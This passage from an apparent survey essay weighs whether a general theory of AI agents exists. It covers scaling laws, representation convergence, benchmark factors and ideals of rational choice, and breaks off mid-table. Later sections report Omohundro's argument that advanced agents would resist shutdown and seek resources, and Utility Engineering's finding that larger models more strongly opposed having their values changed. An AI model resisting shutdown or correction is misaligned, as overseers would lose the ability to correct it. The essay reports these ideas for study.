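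Even two agents with the same tasks may be hard to compare. Suppose one stores its memories in plain form and the other encrypts them. A perfect translation exists between the two, as Nayebi's theorem requires, but a researcher who has learned to read the first agent's memory still can't read the second's. Nayebi acknowledges that the translation can be arbitrarily complex, but replies that in modern deep networks it is at most linear, which would make it easy to find. That claim needs evidence from actual networks, because the theorem puts no limit on complexity. Real networks probably also keep many distinctions that their tasks don't require, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee a match.

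### Predictions about real systems

An engineer can measure the two temperatures in Carnot's formula with a thermometer, but regret is much harder to measure because it depends on the best possible result. A computer can calculate that result for a 20-state world, but nobody knows the best possible success rate at repairing a large program or negotiating with a supplier. Richens's proof also assumes fixed rules, whereas websites change and other agents adapt.

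The theorems do make some predictions in reverse. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, but the most accurate estimate anyone could extract from an agent's choices is less than 40%. By the bound, that agent can't achieve half the best possible success rate on every goal of depth 101. More generally, Richens and colleagues conclude that agents can't be reliably competent over long horizons in areas where nobody can learn how the world works. These predictions limit what an agent can do, whereas Ord's simple half-life law, for all its faults, predicts an actual success rate.

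Nayebi thinks recent models confirm his result. In a forum post also titled *What Capable Agents Must Know*, he notes that he had posted a proof that agents facing mixed tasks need persistent internal variables. A month later, Anthropic reported emotion-like variables of this general kind in its models. He suspects that all sufficiently competent agents will converge on a "universal agent architecture". The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the theorem doesn't specify which variables should appear or how strongly they should affect behaviour. A model trained on human writing could also have learned such variables from how people describe emotions.

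Researchers could run a stricter test in a simulated world where the best possible results are known. They could build several kinds of agent, including a planner, a language model and a network trained only by trial and error, and use bets to extract a world model from each. They could then try to predict which new goals each agent would fail, using only the extracted probabilities. If one formula worked for all of them, Zhou's opponents would have a general principle that predicts behaviour. If agents with equally accurate models failed at different goals, researchers would also need a theory of how each kind of agent uses what it knows.

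## Whether laws and representations carry over between systems

The selection theorems concern what any competent agent must know. Researchers can also look for common structure in existing systems by checking whether what they learned about one holds for the next.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues rest their case for a general theory mostly on evidence of this kind. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with the mechanics of physics. Forces move an object through space, and gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights. The theory should predict averages, such as a network's loss, in ordinary cases, instead of giving guarantees for the worst case. They offer five lines of evidence:

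- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network without nonlinear steps learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and real networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.
- Networks become easier to describe as they approach infinite size, just as a gas does when it has enough molecules. Theorists found the lazy and rich regimes this way.
- Some averages obey simple laws. The loss of a language model, for example, falls as a power of the computing used to train it.
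- Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as learning rate and width, so engineers can reuse a setting from one network in another.
- Systems with different designs often behave alike. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

All of this evidence is about training or its immediate results. None of the team's ten open problems concerns tools, long tasks or other agents, and reinforcement learning appears only in a question about whether solvable models could be applied to it. A finished theory of this kind might help a developer choose a learning rate but not predict whether the resulting agent will delete a customer's records.

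Simon's team largely accepts this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect to need all three, and they place learning mechanics farthest from psychology, which is where most of an agent's behaviour belongs. They also describe today's useful results as "local theories" of small parts of deep learning, so Zhou could agree with most of their account of the field today. He disagrees with them about whether the local theories will combine into a more general one.

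The blogger who later credited the field with cumulative progress was harsher at first. In *Quick Paper Review*, the blogger accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The review argues that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained facts researchers already knew, and that it doesn't even try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, the blogger softened, partly after discovering that Greg Yang's unifying framework had grown out of earlier work at Google Brain and wasn't one brilliant person's isolated achievement.

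A reader of the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning still can't explain the leading language models, the explanation probably lies in the data. The reader's analogy was that almost anything can behave like a gas, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on the particular piece. The critic replied that the learner must matter too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the learner and the data. That seems right to me, but it makes their task harder, because agents that plan, trade or learn from one another produce new kinds of data for the theory to describe.

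### Power laws in pre-training

The best-known law in deep learning relates a model's loss to the amount of calculation, or compute, that its developers spend on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the compute, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that $\alpha$ is about 0.05 for language models. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the removable loss, and removing half of it takes about a million times the compute. The gains are expensive but predictable, so a developer can train a few small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

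The form of the scaling law has carried over better than its constants. Kaplan's team fitted power laws and advised developers with 100 times the compute to make the model about 29 times larger. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues also used power laws but found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so the model should be only ten times larger. Developers who relied on the first constants would have trained models that were too big on too little text.

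Nobody can yet calculate the exponent in advance for a realistic system. Simon and colleagues report that it probably depends mainly on structure in the data, and perhaps also on the architecture and the learning rule. Because the exponent differs between settings, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Engineers similarly use the measured friction of turbulent water without being able to derive it. A theory that predicted the exponent from the data would be much closer to the general principle that Zhou's opponents want.

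### Carrying a learning rate to a wider network

Theory does better with the learning rate, $\eta$. Suppose a network's output is the sum of the signals from $n$ neurons, each multiplied by its own weight, and each signal has a size of about 1. If the output is too low by $e$, a step of gradient descent changes each weight by about $\eta e$. All these changes push the output up, so it rises by about $n\eta e$.

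A learning rate of 0.01 removes the error in exactly one step when the network has 100 neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the same rate moves the output by 100 times the error, and training diverges. Setting the learning rate to 1 divided by the number of neurons removes the error in one step at every width.

Yang's framework extends this reasoning to deep networks. It writes the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{\,c}$$

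and works out the exponent $c$ that each kind of layer needs to keep learning useful features as the network grows. Engineers find $\eta_0$ by trial and error on a narrow, cheap network and reuse it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues show an example with language models of several widths. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as the models get wider, but under Yang's settings it stays almost the same.

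This comes close to passing the prediction test, because a number measured on one network works on another without refitting. It is less clear where this stops working, because the theory describes networks that are wide enough and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths engineers use. *Quick Paper Review* points out that people could have found the same rules by experiment or with a simple model like the one above. That makes the framework less impressive as a tool, but the rules still carry over between networks.

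### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many agents, is a harder test because the model's own behaviour determines what data it learns from. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to look for a law. They mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematical problems and measured its pass rate (the share of its answers that were correct) on 1,000 problems held back from training.

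They found that a power law gave less stable fits than an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The pass rate starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It is halfway between the two when the compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ determines how steeply it climbs. Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the curve up to 45,000 hours.

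Early results didn't follow the law's curve reliably, so the researchers usually left the first 1,500 hours out of their fits. The curve's ceiling also depends on the training method. Doing the final layer's arithmetic more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. A developer therefore has to fit a new curve for each method.

Other researchers use a simpler formula, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) derives it as an approximation to Khatri's curve that holds before the gains level off. The next table shows how this works for an invented model that starts at 21% and has a ceiling of 61%, with $B = 1$. The last column gives a power law that approaches the same ceiling.

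| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | S-shaped curve | Equal gain per doubling | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.3% | 34.1% | below zero |
| 1 | 41.0% | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 57.4% | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 87.1% | 60.6% |

Near the midpoint, the simpler formula is hard to distinguish from the full curve. Far beyond it, the full curve becomes a power law like those that describe pre-training. So three teams studying different stretches of one training run could report three different laws.

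Real data have the same problem. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the S-shaped curve and the simpler formula both fit the observed results almost perfectly. Predictions from both were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. This slightly supports Zhou, who gives planning as one of his examples, although noise can make even a correct law predict badly.

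### The same laws in game-playing agents

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents that aren't language models to play two video games, the shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. The average game score was hard to extrapolate because the points game designers award needn't match an agent's progress. The researchers therefore compared pairs of agents on the same game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

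The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points for each tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another should beat it on nearly 80% of levels. The line gave good predictions for runs up to 100 times larger than those used to fit it. With 100 times the compute, the best network was between seven and eight times larger in both games, not far from Hoffmann's tenfold figure for language models.

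Khatri's curve and Zheng's straight line look different, but a little algebra brings them closer together. Khatri's formula can be rearranged as

$$\frac{R_C - R_0}{A - R_C} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B}$$

The left side, the improvement so far divided by the improvement still to come, grows as a power of compute. Under Zheng's law, the odds that a better-trained agent beats a given opponent also grow as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.6. Simon and colleagues warn that many quantities seem to follow no law until someone plots them in the right way, and plotting odds may be the right way here. But the two ratios are odds of different things, and they could grow in the same form for different reasons.

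Craftax also provided an exception, because over part of the range the best network became smaller as compute increased. The researchers therefore left their smallest budget out of the fit for that game. They connect the pattern to Ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task hinders progress on another. For example, an agent that has learned to collect wood may keep doing that and get little practice at fighting. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws won't exist for every environment. If they are right, a general theory will have to include the environment's structure as a variable.

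### Whether a new curve is a new theory

Developers extrapolate reinforcement learning the same way they extrapolate pre-training, by fitting a curve to small runs and extending it. Sharing this method isn't much evidence of a shared theory, since people also extend curves to predict things as unrelated as car accidents and the paths of comets.

The prediction test favours separate laws. A pre-training law predicts loss, so it cannot by itself predict the pass rate after reinforcement learning. Refitting its constants works only for the late part of the curve. The law for reinforcement learning also has variables that the pre-training law lacks, such as the ceiling set by the training method.

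Theorists have started to combine the laws for pre-training and reinforcement learning into one calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a joint law that predicts the reward after reinforcement learning from the size of the model, the amount of text it read in pre-training and the compute used afterwards.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) begins to explain the shape of the curve. It studies a popular method that rewards each answer according to how it compares with a group of answers to the same question, and derives a simple equation for the whole course of training. An exponential curve that earlier researchers had fitted to their results is a special case of this equation. Physicists call this case overdamped motion, as when a door with a stiff closer shuts slowly without swinging past the frame. The equation accounted for at least 91% of the variation in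 reward during training, across three models and two group sizes.

I would count Khatri's curve as a new local law but not yet as evidence of a separate theory. It appeared in October 2025, and by July 2026 researchers had extended it back to pre-training and derived a related curve from a wider equation. Zhou predicted that local theories would multiply before they merged, but here the multiplying and merging happened almost together.

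### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Models could also represent their inputs in similar ways. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The lists from two models may have different lengths, so researchers can't compare them number by number. They can instead check whether both models place the same things close together, for example whether both put a photograph of a harbour nearer to one of a beach than to one of a kitchen.

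*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. Part of the evidence comes from comparing vision models' representations of pictures with language models' representations of the captions. Larger and better language models had representations more like those of the vision models, although the two kinds of model had learned from different kinds of data.

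One of the measures Huh's team used takes each picture's ten nearest neighbours in one model and counts how many are also among its ten nearest in the other. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. The team found at most about 16%, and left open whether the agreement was weak or was strong but obscured by noise. So even the original evidence showed models becoming more alike from a low starting point.

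Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. One is the length of the lists. A common global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the pictures at once and gives 1 for a perfect match. For lists of purely random numbers, its expected value is about

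$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

where $d$ is the length of each list and $n$ is the number of pictures. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.11 if each list had 128 numbers, but about 0.89 if each had 8,192. Real representations are less random than this, so the effect on them is smaller, but it still favours larger models.

The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304. The more comparisons there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

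Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired each picture with the wrong caption, searched all the layers again for the best match, and repeated this many times. A real score counted only if it exceeded about 95% of the shuffled ones. They then rescaled the scores so that this threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 would become 0.2.

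They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability. The correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which things are neighbours, but not in the overall arrangement or even the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

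### Relations or distances

The measures that failed the correction were global, but they also depended on numerical distances or similarities, whereas the neighbour measure depends only on which items are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by using a measure that was global but ignored numerical distances. For each model, the researchers joined all 1,024 pictures into the shortest possible network, which always has 1,023 links. They then counted how many links the two models had in common.

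On the same 204 pairs of models, this global measure gave almost the same results as the neighbour measure. Every pair agreed more than would be expected by chance, and agreement generally increased with the models' size. The two measures also ranked the pairs in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.968). So the agreement isn't only local, contrary to what Gröger's team had thought.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. A strictness setting $\tau$ controlled how much credit was lost:

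$$\text{credit} = e^{-|\log(\text{ratio of the two lengths})|/\tau}$$

If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link keeps 91% of its credit when $\tau$ is 1, 39% when $\tau$ is 0.1, and almost none when $\tau$ is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

| Strictness $\tau$ | Shared neighbours | Shared links in the global network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
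| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement fell at nearly the same rate at both scales, and the advantage of larger models faded as the test became stricter. The researchers conclude that models converge on relations much more than on distances.

The last row looks worse than it is, because at a $\tau$ of 0.01 lengths must match to within about 1%. Ignoring the correction for chance, all three figures for neighbours are roughly what we would expect if the distances differed by 16% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. An average difference of 16% doesn't show that the models share a scale, because distances between close neighbours may not vary much in any model.

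Agreement on relations is useful to Zhou's opponents, but limited. It fits Nayebi's theorem, under which agents with the same tasks must make the same distinctions but can label them differently. A theory about which things a model treats as alike might therefore carry over to other models. A theory that depends on exact distances, such as one predicting how far a representation must move before the model's answer changes, might need new measurements for each model.

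These studies also don't show that competence causes the agreement. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the agreement comes from structure in the data. Pictures and captions describe the same world, so models trained on them could agree regardless of what their tasks demanded. The studies also used models that only process pictures or captions. Researchers could repeat them with agents by comparing how two agents represent the same stage of a task and checking whether agents with similar representations also make the same mistakes.

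### A general factor in benchmark scores

Performance is easier to compare than representations, because developers publish test scores for most models. If models that are good at mathematics are usually also good at coding and reading, a single number may describe most of the differences in their scores.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto looked for such a number in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard test scores across dozens of public language models, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family of models, ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training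 compute.

They also used scores on ordinary tests to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks. This is some of the best evidence that a law for models can carry over to agents, although the tasks were short by current standards.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model one ability $a$, and gives each benchmark a difficulty $d$ and a steepness $s$. The expected score is

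$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(a-d)}}$$

This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. But the index is built on the assumption that one number is enough, so it can't confirm that assumption. In 2025, Epoch's Greg Burnham analysed the components of benchmark scores and found a general factor, then a second one that separated out models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. He called the second factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it.

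A large general factor need not mean that one mechanism produces all the scores. Suppose ten benchmarks test ten separate skills, each with its own mechanism, and more compute improves them all. If compute accounts for 80% of the variation in each score, any two scores have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8. The share of the variation that the first component explains is then

$$\frac{1+9\rho}{10} = 82\%$$

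If a researcher includes only models with similar amounts of compute, so that the variation due to compute falls to a sixteenth of what it was, the correlation drops to 0.2 and the first component explains only 28%. The skills and their mechanisms are the same as before, so a figure like 80% depends on which models the researcher chose as well as on the models themselves.

Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he inferred that pupils differed in a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores could follow the same pattern without a general ability. If there are 1,000 small, independent skills and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the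 first principal component explains about 55% of the variation, although no general ability exists.

Thomson's explanation is plausible for language models. Baherwani's team found that a model can suddenly gain one ability when it learns a particular attention pattern, and performance on a reading or coding test probably depends on many such patterns.

### Uneven abilities

Models can be much better at some tasks than others even if one factor explains all the differences between the models. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on coding, and 5%, 15% and 25% on using a computer by sight. A single factor ranks them perfectly on both tests, yet all three are far better at coding. Principal component analysis doesn't show this gap because it first subtracts each test's average score.

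Real models are uneven in this way, as METR's much shorter time horizons for using a computer by sight show. In an early experiment, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues (2023) gave business consultants a range of tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it finished about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a task chosen to be just beyond those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. Newer models can do more, but the experiment shows why a user can't judge a model's reliability on one task from its success on another that looks similar.

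A single overall score also doesn't show differences between models of similar ability. Three newer models in Kim's study had the same general ability score, so an evaluator relying on it would have expected them to do equally well at web research, but one was clearly better than the others.

To find out whether the general factor reflects a shared mechanism, researchers would have to change one ability at a time. They could train one copy of a model further on mathematics and another on using a computer by sight, then test both on everything else. If one mechanism produced most of the scores, training either skill should improve the others by roughly the amounts the factor predicts. If the gains stayed mostly within the trained skill, the scores would have been rising together because developers improve many skills at once. In that case, a theory of how models learn mathematics might not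 apply to how they learn to use a computer.

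## Whether more capable agents approach one ideal of rationality

A model can make the same kind of bad choice in mathematics and computer use even if it learns them through separate mechanisms. This suggests another route to a general theory. As an agent makes fewer mistakes, it behaves more like one that makes none, and a single theory might describe that faultless agent whatever its design. Economists can similarly often predict what a firm in a competitive market will charge without studying its managers, because a firm that charges much more than that loses its customers. If developers and competitors keep removing exploitable mistakes, a theory of ideal choice should describe AI agents better as they improve.

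### Expected utility and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem of this theory in the 1940s. It applies to an agent that chooses among gambles and meets four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
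- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both gambles doesn't change which one it prefers.

For any such agent, there is a number for each outcome, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(o_i)$$

Here the gamble $L$ gives outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$. Suppose a delivery agent's utilities are 100 for a parcel that arrives on time, 60 for a late one and 0 for a lost one. A fast route that delivers 70% of parcels on time and loses the rest has an expected utility of 70. A slow route that delivers half on time and half late has an expected utility of 80, so the agent takes the slow route. With those three utilities, a researcher could predict the agent's choice between any two routes, whether the agent is a language model or a person.

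The usual reason to expect agents to meet these conditions is that breaking them can cost money. Suppose an agent choosing between two laptops prefers the one that is better on more features. Laptop X has the best battery, then Y, then Z. Y has the best screen, then Z, then X. Z is the lightest, then X, then Y. The agent prefers X to Y for its battery and weight, Y to Z for its battery and screen, and Z to X for its screen and weight.

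If the agent owns Z and will pay $10 for any improvement, a trader can sell it Y, then X, then Z again. It then has its original laptop and $30 less. If it began with $300, ten rounds would take all of it. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it shows that even a sensible-looking rule can be exploited. But the agent loses money only if someone offers it those trades, so competition may never remove a flaw that nobody exploits.

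An agent can also avoid being pumped without meeting all four conditions. Suppose it can't rank a laptop against a phone, and still can't when $20 is added to the laptop. It might swap the laptop and $20 for the phone, then the phone for the laptop alone, and lose $20. It can prevent this by never accepting something worse than what it has already given up. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will* uses an argument of this kind against the idea that capable agents must have preferences over every possible state of the world. It also points out that chess programs play at a superhuman level while considering only legal moves. They don't need to rank anything outside the game to play well.

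### AIXI and universal intelligence

The expected-utility theorem doesn't tell an agent what probabilities to use. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built an answer into *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as average success across all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

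Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far. It gives shorter programs more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them.

No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever produce an answer. Hutter also designed a version that runs only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed time. A limit of 100 bits still allows about $10^{30}$ programs. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would take about 40,000 years to choose each action.

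An ideal can be useful even if nobody can build it, as Carnot's limit is for engines, but nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real agent. Its definition also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a contrived choice of language, AIXI can behave in one fixed way forever because it wrongly assigns a high probability to disaster if it deviates. Researchers can build approximations to AIXI that need less computation, but the agent's behaviour then depends on the shortcuts they choose, which AIXI's definition doesn't specify.

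### Shared subgoals

A theory of ideal agents might make useful predictions even if nobody knows the agents' goals. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected goal-seeking systems to try to understand and improve themselves, and then to turn their goals into utility functions and try to behave like the rational agents of economics. On this view, both self-improvement and competition would move agents towards the ideal. In the talk *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, he describes a chess robot that would acquire resources and protect itself, although nobody had built in either aim, because it can't win games if it is switched off.

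Counting shows why such subgoals might be common. Suppose a robot can be switched off or stay on and bring about any one of nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will want to stay on in nine cases out of ten. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a robot to accept being switched off. The argument also predicts only that robots will tend to want to stay on, not how much a particular robot would give up to do so.

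### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether a simple theory of ideal reasoning exists. He called the belief that it does "realism about rationality". Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum has an exact formula, mass times velocity. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its environment. He also thought people might have no single set of consistent beliefs and goals that a much more intelligent version of them would keep.

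His critics replied that biologists do have a mathematical theory of evolution. In its simplest model, if carriers of a gene leave 1% more offspring than others, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation. The gene then takes about 920 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, whether the organism is a moth or a bacterium. The theory can't predict which gene in moths will have that advantage, so a biologist has to study moths to find out. Similarly, expected-utility theory predicts an agent's choices only once someone has supplied the agent's utilities and probabilities.

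Other replies discussed how much such a theory would help. One researcher who studied ideal agents denied believing in a true rationality, and did the work to become less confused about agency. *Something like realism about rationality*, a short guide to the debate, notes that the participants also disagree about what the debate is about. Ngo now largely accepts the view he once criticised.

One of the sceptics' best arguments was that better agents might be harder to describe, because better algorithms often are. For example, the school method of multiplying two large square matrices is short, but faster methods are more complicated, and the fastest known in theory are more complicated still. The obvious reply is that a simple procedure can discover a complicated algorithm.

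That reply is true of deep learning, but it shows that the method that produced the agent is simple, not that the agent is. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods which make use of more computation have far outperformed those that rely on human knowledge. His history is good evidence that one way of building AI can work in many fields, but it can't show that one theory describes what those methods build. Sutton himself doubts that there is a simple account of what they build. He calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex and advises researchers to build in only the methods that can discover them.

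### The best strategy when thinking is costly

Real agents need time and energy to compute, so the ideal agent may be the wrong standard for them. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. This can be the best strategy when searching takes a lot of time or effort.

Suppose an agent is choosing a supplier. Each supplier's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and checking one costs $c$ points. If the best so far scores $r$, the next has a probability of $(100-r)/100$ of beating it, by an average of $(100-r)/2$. The agent should stop when the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost:

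$$\frac{(100-r)^2}{200} = c$$

| Cost of each check | Good enough score | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 50 |

The agents in the first and last rows would behave very differently, but one formula describes both. As checking gets cheaper, the agent comes closer to choosing the best supplier, as the argument from ideal choice implies.

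A change in the environment can change the strategy itself. Suppose the agent meets a known number of suppliers one at a time, must accept or reject each immediately, and can tell only whether each is better than the earlier ones. To have the best chance of getting the top supplier, it should reject about the first 37% and then accept the next one that is better than all of those. No value of $r$ in the table gives this rule. Mathematicians can derive both strategies from the theory of optimal stopping, but only after describing each environment.

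Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a general standard called bounded optimality in 1995. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program for its machine and environment. The definition covers every agent, but finding the best program is usually too hard in practice, so scientists may have to study trading agents and coding agents separately. Local theories would then return because the calculation is hard, which is the sense of separation that best fits Zhou's forecast.

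More powerful hardware doesn't always bring an agent much closer to the ideal of an agent with unlimited computation. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line needs about 35 times the computation to look one move further ahead. With 100 times the computation, it could look only about 1.3 moves further. People also give better agents harder problems, so the gap between what an agent does and what an ideal agent would do may stay wide.

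### Preferences in larger language models

Whether AI systems are approaching the ideal is partly a matter for experiment. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

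$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the model is equally likely to choose either outcome. If they differ by twice the square root in the formula, it should choose the better outcome about 98% of the time.

The largest models' choices formed a cycle, like the laptop buyer's, in less than 1% of groups of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for random choices. A utility function predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to its expected utility. When Mazeika's team asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

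Larger models also had more similar utilities. Two perfectly rational agents can want opposite things, so this similarity does not show that the models are approaching one ideal of rationality. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it comes from overlapping training data.

One result suggests that larger models move away from the ideal. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. Larger models' answers better fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum $A$ after $t$ months is worth $A/(1+kt)$ today. If $k$ is 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, so the agent prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $1,150 is worth $479 today and the $1,000 is worth $455, so the agent prefers the $1,150.

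A trader could exploit this. An agent due $1,000 in a year would pay $10 to receive $1,150 two months later instead. When the year is up, it would pay another $10 to take the $1,000 immediately. An agent with exponential discounting, in which each month's delay reduces value by the same fraction, would never switch back. Mazeika's team did not observe such reversals, because one of the options was always immediate, but a model that kept using the same curve could make them.

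The evidence on Omohundro's subgoals is mixed. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as he would expect. However, their preference for non-coercive power did not change with size, and their aversion to coercive power increased. Developers train models to avoid harmful behaviour, so they may have counteracted a drive for power, or the drive may not have been there.

### Coherent answers that fail to predict other behaviour

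A good fit to a fixed list of choices is a fairly easy test to pass. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from Mazeika's list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make a ladder with seven rungs. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should still prefer it when the outcome has more of what makes it attractive. The researchers compared every rung of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which the model's preference for the ladder statement never fell as the statement improved.

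The table gives results for three sizes of GPT-5.4. The last two columns show how often each step would have to go the right way to produce those scores if the six steps were independent.

| Model | No reversals, reasoning off | No reversals, reasoning on | Per step, off | Per step, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 80% | 91% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 90% | 95% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 86% | 91% |

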